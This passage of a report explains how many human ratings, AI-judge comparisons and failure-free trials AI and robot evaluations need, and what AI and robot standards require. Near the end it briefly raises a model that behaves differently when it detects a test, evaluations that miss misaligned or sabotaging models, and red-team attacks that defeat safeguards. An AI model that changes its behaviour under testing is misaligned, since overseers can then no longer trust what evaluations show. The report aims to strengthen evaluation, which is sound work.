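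At that stage the scores were still imprecise. With 100 raters, the 95% intervals for the seven systems' scores averaged about 21 points wide on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. The order of two systems settles sooner than their scores because, as with two answers, only an error larger than the gap between them can reverse it. If the true win rate is 60%, for example, about 190 judgements are usually enough to show which system is better, but they measure the win rate only to within 7 percentage points either way. Measuring it to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,300.

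Systems with close scores take far more judgements to separate. In the full speech ranking, the top system led the second by 72 points. On the usual Elo scale, that implies a 60% win rate, which about 190 independent judgements could detect. The next two systems were only 5.5 points apart, which implies a win rate of about 50.8%. Anand and colleagues could not separate them, although each had taken part in more than 33,000 comparisons. Separating them by direct comparison would take about 32,000 independent judgements.

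With 1,000 independent votes on two such systems, the worse one would lead about 31% of the time. If the count were 505 to 495, the order would reverse if six of the leader's voters switched. A few votes can decide which of two neighbouring systems ranks higher, even when the leaderboard as a whole looks stable.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting the last few pairs of systems in order can take many more comparisons than the rest. The study compared eight systems on four kinds of robot, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Random samples of about 1,123 comparisons put 90% of pairs in the same order as the full data, but 95% agreement took about 4,755, more than 80% of the data. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so at 95% agreement one or two pairs were still in a different order on average.

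Splitting the data by site was a harder test, because the two halves had no comparisons in common. For two of the robots, rankings from the two halves agreed on about 85% of pairs. For a third, the low-cost SO-101 arm, they agreed on only 59%, compared with 50% expected by chance, so its ranking depended heavily on which sites took part.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested active matchmaking, which favours pairs whose next comparison should reduce uncertainty most. It reached about 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairing needed about 1,000. The ranking used task success instead of votes, with an adjustment for task difficulty, so these numbers may not apply to preferences. Ranking by votes may take more comparisons, because people can disagree about which run was better even when they agree on which one succeeded.

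Choosing informative prompts can also reduce the number of judgements needed. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well each question separated 18 language models. In coding, maths and specialist knowledge, the most informative 10% of questions produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking. The researchers chose those questions using the same models' answers, so a much stronger model might need different ones.

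### Tests that may stop early

An evaluator who doesn't know how strongly people prefer one system can't choose the right number of judgements in advance. Repeating an ordinary significance test as judgements arrive, and stopping at the first significant result, produces too many false positives. With ten evenly spaced checks, the false positive rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 19%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test called N-SCORE that evaluators can check after every trial. It resembles a series of bets on the new system. The evidence starts at 1, and after each trial the evaluator multiplies it by

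$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

The scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and so does the stake $\xi$, which depends only on earlier results. For a vote, the winner scores 1 and the loser 0. With a stake of 0.2, each vote for the new system multiplies the evidence by 1.2 and each vote against it by 0.8. If the new system is no better, the evidence can't grow on average, whatever the stakes, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop when the evidence reaches 20 and conclude, at the 5% level, that the new system is better.

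The test needs fewer votes when one system has a larger lead. With the best possible stake, the evidence reaches 20 after about 150 votes on average if the true win rate is 60%, and after about nine if it is 90%. A real test takes somewhat longer because a good stake has to be found as the votes come in.

Snyder and colleagues applied this and similar tests to results from an earlier robot study, planned for 2,000 simulated runs and 500 runs on real robots. With pass-or-fail scores, stopping early saved 25–35% of the simulated runs and 16–25% of the real ones. Scores that gave partial credit for completed steps raised the savings to about 70% of the simulated runs and 45% of the real ones. Partial credit helps because it counts a robot that finishes most of a task before failing as better than one that never moves, while a pass-or-fail score treats them as equal.

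The savings in runs came from tasks with a clear winner. In simulation with partial credit, N-SCORE needed 198 runs in total to find a winner on four of the five tasks, instead of the planned 1,600. On the fifth, it used all 400 runs and found no difference. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the test often ends when the winner's results are unusually good by chance.

N-SCORE requires independent trials, so a long run of votes from one rater could make the test stop too soon. An evaluator could avoid this by treating each rater as a single trial and scoring each system by its share of that rater's votes.

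### What a single AI judge can measure

AI judges can make thousands of comparisons at little cost, but each one has its own tastes, just as a human rater does. Atul Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 AI judgements to see how much this limits evaluations. The measure was reliability, which is 1 when differences in the measured scores come entirely from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches

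$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

In this formula, $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the systems' true scores, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how far one judge's opinions of particular systems differ from the average judge's. If a judge likes one system's style, that preference affects the scores the judge gives that system on every question, so adding questions can't remove it.

When nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, scored answers one at a time, the ceiling on reliability ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of questions. With only the six current models as judges, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, two judges scoring 30 questions with the benchmark's own instructions were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. A single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions.

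Asking judges to choose between two answers raised the ceiling to 0.986, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. By comparison, the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7 points. Evaluators can balance out this order bias by showing every pair in both orders.

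A highly reliable judge can still fail to detect small differences. The systems in this experiment were easy to rank because their win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. With one judge and 500 prompts, and with each pair of responses judged in both orders, the smallest significant difference between two systems' win rates was 10.1 points. Of the published improvements, 70% fell below the thresholds for their benchmarks. A true difference of 10.1 points would be significant only about half the time, and a difference would have to be about 14 points to be detected 80% of the time.

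Anand says most published improvements fall below the thresholds because 7 points is a small effect to detect in a few hundred win-or-lose results. But given the study's variances, adding prompts would help little. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the smallest significant difference would still be about 9.2 points. With 500 prompts, adding a second judge lowers it from 10.1 to 7.5 points.

Adding judges helps less if they share biases. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. The design effect also applies to panels of judges, so 32 judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be worth about two independent judges. A shared bias can also make AI judges look reliable, because the ceiling measures their agreement with each other, not with people.

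AI and human rankings sometimes match. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 human comparisons of videos showing six robot policies in simulation. A model that scored progress from the video and the simulator's data ranked all six policies in the same order as people did.

Li and colleagues ranked language models in three subject areas, using a reward model in place of human voters. With their own reward model, trained on more than 5 million human preferences, the rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the matching public leaderboards. With a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.54. Rankings that also used questions with known answers changed much less.

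### Correcting AI judgements with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human judgements to correct the bias in many AI ones. Suppose an AI judge prefers the new system in 62% of 20,000 comparisons. On a random 1,000 of those comparisons, the judge prefers it in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge is 6 points too favourable on that sample, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 6 = 56%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this kind of correction is right on average, however biased the judge is.

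Without the correction, tests on biased AI scores can show a difference between equally good systems. This happened with ordinary tests in simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), while the corrected tests kept false positives under control.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, analyse a version that gives the AI scores a weight, $\lambda$:

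$$\lambda\,\bar f_{\text{AI only}}+\overline{(y-\lambda f)}_{\text{both}}$$

Here $f$ is the AI judge's score for a comparison and $y$ is the human one. The first average covers comparisons that only the AI judged, and the second covers those that people judged as well. With the best $\lambda$, and far more AI judgements than human ones, the variance is smaller than with human judgements alone by a factor of

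$$1-\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the AI and human scores. At a correlation of 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so 1,000 human labels do the work of about 1,960. At 0.3 they do the work of only about 1,100. If the AI judges just 1,000 further comparisons instead of a very large number, a correlation of 0.7 makes the 1,000 human labels worth about 1,320.

A correlation of 0.7 with single human choices is hard to reach because people disagree with each other. For evenly split choices, the squared correlation can't exceed $2A-1$, where $A$ is the rate of agreement between raters. At 73% agreement the limit is 0.46, so even a perfect predictor of people's average preferences would make 1,000 labels only as informative as about 1,850. A judge that only picks a winner, and matches individual raters 73% of the time, would make them as informative as about 1,270, which is still useful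 when AI judgements are nearly free.

If the weight $\lambda$ is fixed at 1, a judge that disagrees with raters on more than a quarter of evenly split choices makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A well-chosen $\lambda$ prevents this by reducing the judge's influence, but estimating it requires enough human labels. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* requires at least 15 human labels to run, which is far too few to detect a small lead.

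The comparisons sent to people also need to be representative of the rest. If an evaluator sends people only the difficult cases, the judge's average error on those cases won't match its error elsewhere. Most versions of the method also assume that evaluators choose pairs of systems without looking at earlier results, but active matchmaking uses those results to choose pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to pairs chosen this way, and its guarantees hold even if the Bradley–Terry model or another assumed preference model is wrong.

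AI judgements can't make up for a shortage of human raters. In the earlier example, 1,000 judgements from 20 people were worth about 290 independent ones, mainly because 20 people are a small sample of human tastes. An AI judge with a correlation of 0.7 would raise that to only about 340, since it can predict which answers are generally better but not how those 20 people differ from everyone else.

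## How many trials show that failures are rare

Preference comparisons are relative judgements, so they cannot show that a system rarely fails. Raters might always prefer a delivery robot that hits someone once in 1,000 trips to one that does so once in 100, yet the safer robot would still be too dangerous to use. To show that failures are rare, the evaluator needs to run trials of one system and record each as a pass or a failure, using a definition set in advance.

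### The margin around a success rate

If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the 95% margin of error after $n$ trials is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each policy ten times on each of the 120 simulated robot-arm tasks in their *RoboLab* benchmark. With ten trials, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50%, and about 19 points near 90%. With 100 trials, the margins shrink to about 10 and 6 points. Yang and colleagues therefore report averages over many tasks, and recommend at least 100 runs per policy for comparisons on a single task.

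Many papers don't give enough information to work out the margin. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on controlling robot hands and found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a reported success rate.

The formula is also wrong when every trial has the same result, because it then gives a margin of zero. *HandsOn* (2026), another robot-hand benchmark with ten trials per task, warns that 0 successes out of 10 does not mean the true success rate is zero. Likewise, 0 failures out of 10 does not mean the true failure rate is zero. A system that fails in one use out of five has an 11% chance of completing ten trials without a failure.

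### What a clean record can show

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit $p^*$, an evaluator needs enough clean trials that a system failing at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

$$(1-p^*)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p^*)}\approx\frac{3}{p^*}$$

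The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p^*$, $\ln(1-p^*)$ is about $-p^*$. Making the limit ten times stricter therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Time to review the clean trials, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | Half an hour |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 5 hours |
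| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 50 hours |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | 50,000 hours |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, stresses that the result is an upper bound on the failure rate, not a measurement of it. After 299 trials without a failure, the true rate could be 0.9% or zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) likewise reports an upper limit of 13.9% on its evaluation method's false-positive rate, after a test with no false detections on 20 components. That limit was below the 20% tolerance set beforehand, but the paper states that this does not show the rate is zero.

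*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If a model produced no harmful output on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, that would put its harm rate below 0.57%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get the same result 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

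Showing that a safety measure has worked takes even more trials. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes about 3,700 prompts for each model, compared with 299 to show that one model is below 1%.

The right limit on the failure rate depends on how often people will use the system. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates industrial robots, points out that a robot with a 95% success rate per job has only a 36% chance of completing 20 jobs in a row. At 99%, the chance is 82%. It takes 59 shifts of 20 jobs each, or 1,180 jobs, all without a failure, to show that at least 95% of such shifts will be free of failures.

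### The cost of a failure

If one of the planned 299 trials fails, the evaluator can no longer claim a failure rate below 1%. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and a plan that allows two needs 628. The evaluator has to choose the plan before testing. If the evaluator plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever exactly one fails, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

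A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the plan allows up to two failures in 628 trials, the same system passes about 97% of the time. Running about twice as many trials can therefore make sense for a developer who expects a few failures.

Weaker claims need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs of a simulated four-legged robot without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It suggests adding runs only while success still looks possible. This can save many trials, but the evaluator needs a test that accounts for repeated checks, as with the sequential comparisons in the previous section.

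### When judges miss failures

If judges notice only 80% of failures, a system with a 1% failure rate appears to fail in just 0.8% of trials. The number of clean trials needed then rises from 299 to 373:

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.8\times0.01)}\approx 373$$

An evaluator can estimate the detection rate by planting known failures among the outputs. If judges catch 80 out of 100, the true detection rate could be as low as about 72%, so a cautious evaluator would plan about 415 trials. The estimate is useful only if the planted failures are about as hard to notice as real ones.

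An average detection rate can also hide a type of failure that judges never catch, such as the broken web links that Anthropic's crowdworkers overlooked.

Automatic checks can make similar mistakes. In tests for *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the software recorded a success in five of 200 simulated scenes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those five scenes and watched a recording of every other claimed success.

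False alarms, by contrast, make safe systems fail the test. If judges wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs, a system that never fails has only a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a flag. When real failures are rare, most flags are false. If 0.1% of outputs are real failures and the same judges catch 80% of them, only about 7% of flags are correct. A second reviewer can check the flagged cases, but any real failure the reviewer dismisses lowers the detection rate further.

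### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

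Fixing faults as testing reveals them doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a model to one program's record of failures and predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their example, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

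Such strict targets can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

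Software that can run faster than real time is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test of each input takes 0.1 seconds, testing to their one-in-a-billion standard would take 16 days. A developer can run millions of chatbot conversations in parallel, but someone still has to judge them. Judging 3 million conversations at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

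Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), observing that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They argue that with enough trials, the main doubts shift to whether the test equipment and the method of recognising failures can be trusted. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because systems differ in how much testing is feasible and how good the other evidence is.

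### Other sources of evidence

Stress testing can provide more evidence per trial than ordinary use. Suppose that a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful attack is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. According to Kaur, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts in a row without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

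The attack has to succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a model they know has the flaw. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. An attack with 100 prompts, each based on earlier replies, counts as one trial, not 100. Even a very good stress test doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often users create the conditions that expose a flaw.

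Breaking a dangerous task into steps can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that start an AI agent at each milestone of such a task and count how often it succeeds. The evaluator hopes to see no successes. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, its success rate at each could still be 8.8%, but its chance of passing all four in a row would then be 0.006%.

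The strength of the claim depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 tests support a claim that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests support that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check this assumption.

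Simulation allows many more trials, but real trials still limit what the results can show. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as the real-robot comparisons in RoboArena. That is encouraging, though a random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24, and a correct ranking does not establish a failure rate. For a safety claim, an evaluator could match each real trial with a simulated one and use the fact that

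$$P(\text{real failure})\le P(\text{simulated failure})+P(\text{real failure, simulated pass})$$

A million simulations without a failure can show that the simulated failure rate is tiny, but only real trials can limit the rate of real failures that the simulator misses. Even if 299 matched pairs of simulated and real trials include no such failure, that rate could still be almost 1%. Correcting simulated results with real ones, as prediction-powered inference does for AI judgements, doesn't solve this problem, because a real sample without failures can't show which failures the simulator misses.

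Prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed. If a system either has no fault or has one that causes failures in 1% of uses, an evaluator who considers the two equally likely needs 293 clean trials to become 95% sure that there is no fault. An evaluator who starts 90% sure needs only 75. But if the possible fault causes one failure in a million uses, an evaluator who starts 90% sure still needs about 750,000. The evaluator also has to justify starting at 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is little hard evidence about how much recommended development practices improve reliability.

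Developers can instead release a system in stages and learn from its use. After 3,000 clean trials, they can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%, so the next 30,000 uses could include about 30 failures. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have looser requirements early in service, but they see this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Staged release makes most sense when failures are easy to notice and reverse. It doesn't suit systems where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because the test is meant to prevent that failure in real use.

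### When trials do not resemble real use

The zero-failure rule assumes that trials are independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families based on the same template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family usually handles the others. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Trials are also not independent when a robot works without a reset between jobs, because an object dropped during one job can get in the way of the next.

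Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent either. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a harmful answer to four of the prompts. This puts the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer in five tries between about 0.3% and 3.1%. The share of answers that are harmful matters more to users, but readers can't calculate it because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

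The rule also assumes that trials are a random sample of real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test never includes, the failure rate could be 1% even after a million trials without a failure. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

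Small changes in test conditions can have a large effect on a policy's success rate. In two simple RoboLab tasks, the best policy succeeded 95% of the time when the starting positions of objects varied over a range of 20 cm, but 62.5% of the time when the range was 30 cm. No number of trials with the 20 cm range would have revealed this drop.

Attackers make random sampling even less informative because they search for inputs that cause failures. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may make up only one in a billion ordinary requests, but once someone finds it, others can copy it. A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore does not show that failures will be rare under deliberate misuse.

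Trials run before an update may no longer count after it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in it is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A developer who updates a model every month and wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% each time would need nearly 36,000 failure-free trials a year, unless other evidence showed that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

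A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur notes that if a model's behaviour throughout an evaluation depends on one decision about whether it is being tested, its answers are not independent evidence. Ten thousand harmless answers may then show only that the model detected the test.

Claims about catastrophic risk also raise the question of whether a developer's methods would have revealed a problem. Outside reviewers can examine this when they have access to the developer's full report. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had shared an unredacted version.

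Suppose an investigation always clears an aligned model, but also clears a misaligned one (a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend) 90% of the time. A clean result is then only weak evidence of alignment, and repeating the investigation adds nothing if it misses the same problem each time. Developers could instead test their methods on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned and report how many they catch, although a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to detect.

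## What safety standards ask for and what a minimum could specify

Developers and evaluators normally decide for themselves how many raters to hire and how many trials to run. A safety standard could set a minimum, but most AI standards and official guides published or in draft by late 2026 do not. One proposal listed by BSI, the UK's national standards body, explicitly leaves the number unspecified.

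ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is a proposed international specification for testing systems that answer text prompts with text, such as chatbots. It would cover red-teaming and other methods, such as benchmarks. ISO/IEC, a partnership of two international standards bodies, plans to describe what an assessment should cover but not to give "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)". By June 2026, a working group had prepared a draft.

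One of the proposal's main arguments for a standard is that current methods are fragmented, which makes results hard to compare. Without a minimum, one developer could test 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could report finding no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the first result puts the harm rate below 5.8% and the second puts it below 0.06%. Readers could still compare the two results if the standard required developers to publish the number of prompts and the resulting upper limit on the harm rate.

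### Standards that leave the numbers to developers

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A draft standard can change before publication.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Under this specification, developers choose their tests by assessing the system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). It also covers measures of test coverage, which describe how much of a system or its data the tests have exercised. Coverage is different from sample size, because a robot could attempt every kind of household task once without showing how often it fails at any of them. According to the specification, the "ground truth" in human labels may not match the real world.

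A draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, deals more directly with statistics. It covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when conditions change. The December 2025 text (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires developers to set a threshold before the assessment, justify it, and use test data that represent the intended conditions. It gives no minimum sample size, and for sequences of actions, such as a robot's, it recommends only a "sufficient number". Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development.

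One of the draft's methods counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, however few tests were run. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten tests without a failure, and would then meet a threshold of 1%. Its chance of passing 100 tests without a failure is only 0.6%, so requiring a minimum number of tests would reduce the problem. Comparing the upper confidence limit with the threshold, instead of the measured rate, would solve it without a fixed minimum. The draft mentions confidence intervals in an example about resampling data, but does not require one for this decision.

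Human judgement plays a small part in the draft. In one type of assessment, a person interprets which parts of an input influenced the output. The draft warns that generalising from such interpretations amplifies the person's bias, but it doesn't specify how many people are needed or how closely they must agree.

European standards matter more legally because they support the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*,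 it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's public draft *prEN 18286* (2025) required providers to document "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting test results. The provider chooses those limits. The draft also required reproducible tests and validation before release, including after modifications too small to count as "substantial". It recommended that providers consider consulting people whose rights a system could affect, such as workers before an employer uses AI to manage them. Consultation can show which harms to test for, but it does not measure how many people prefer one behaviour to another.

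A companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, was still a draft in late 2026. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has a section on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. The German public enquiry listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) closed on 11 November.

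Standards on accuracy and robustness could set more specific requirements, but both are at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which leaves more time to write the standards.

### Voluntary guidance for evaluators

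The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, and two of its recent documents deal with benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers automated tests, not how to run a panel of human raters.

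The second document, AI 800-3, is a finished report on statistical methods, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. If a benchmark has 200 questions, asking each one many times can measure the first almost exactly, but the second stays uncertain because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Tests on 22 language models showed that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on all similar questions.

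The same distinction applies when developers test a robot in five kitchens. Thousands of runs can show how well it works in those five, but developers need to test it in more kitchens to support a claim about kitchens in general. NIST's *New Report* concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" and leaves evaluators to choose a method that suits their aims. A more recent NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), similarly describes how organisations can design their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

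Government bodies from nine countries and the EU produced the most detailed guidance on sample size, in July 2026. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, they recommend that evaluators:

- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items
- run several trials per item
- report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval
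- check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

Evaluators may also use several AI judges, calculate their agreement, and apply prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting AI judgements with human ones. The guide gives no minimum number of items, trials or human raters.

The guide does suggest, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the test items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, that leaves 200 to 300 for the result, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points either way for a score near 50%. The guide notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can keep more for the final test.

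The guide is also limited mainly to tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluator who wants to show that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice, or that people prefer its answers, needs other guidance.

### China's fixed numbers

China does set minimum numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, gives basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but in practice services have to meet its thresholds in the assessment for filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

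A summary by Tech Jacks Solutions lists the main figures. Assessors put 1,000 test questions to the service, and at least 90% of the outputs must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse to answer. Assessors ask 300 of these, and the service must refuse at least 95%. People check 4,000 items sampled from the training data. A 2024 version, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, already had sections on question banks and refusal tests.

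If the questions are independent, 1,000 are enough to distinguish services two percentage points above the 90% threshold from those two points below it. A service with a true rate of 88% has only a 3% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 92% has a 99% chance. Every provider takes the same test, and a regulator can easily check whether a provider passed.

But a service can pass with 100 unacceptable outputs out of 1,000, so passing doesn't show that harmful answers are rare. A model that gives dangerous advice once in 200 conversations could easily pass. Showing that no more than 0.1% of answers are harmful would take about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer. The refusal test is less precise than the main test because it has fewer questions. If a service refuses exactly 95% of the 300 questions, its true refusal rate could be about 2.5 points higher or lower. Neither test measures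 whether people prefer one acceptable answer to another.

### Robot standards

Robot safety standards contain many numbers, but they were written mainly for hazards such as crushing and collisions. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Robot safety functions, such as an emergency stop, commonly need to meet "performance level d", which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from component failure records, the use of duplicate circuits, and the share of faults that the system detects, rather than by running a robot for millions of hours.

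This calculation doesn't work for a policy trained on human comparisons. A neural network can fail on an unfamiliar object even when every component works perfectly, and no table lists failure rates for unfamiliar objects. Developers can instead limit the harm a bad decision can do, for example by having a separate safety system cap the robot's speed and force.

The limits for robots that touch people use human judgements. ISO first published these limits in 2016 and now includes them in ISO 10218. They are based partly on a study in which 100 adults reported when pressure at 29 places on the body became painful. Developers can use the limits without recruiting their own panel. But the study measured pain, and a robot can stay within every limit while moving in a way that alarms people.

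ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, comes closer to addressing learned behaviour. It requires that wrong autonomous decisions do not create an unacceptable risk, and developers can meet this requirement by making decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. Neither standard specifies a minimum number of trials for a learned policy or a test of which behaviour people prefer.

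Humanoids raise a further problem, because cutting the power can make one fall on someone. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. It was still an early draft in 2025 and focused mainly on stability.

### The picture-quality minimum

Television engineers have had a standard minimum number of raters for decades. Recommendation BT.500, from the International Telecommunication Union, covers tests in which viewers judge picture quality. Its 2023 edition, BT.500-15, recommends at least 15 observers. Researchers may use fewer for an exploratory study but should label it "informal".

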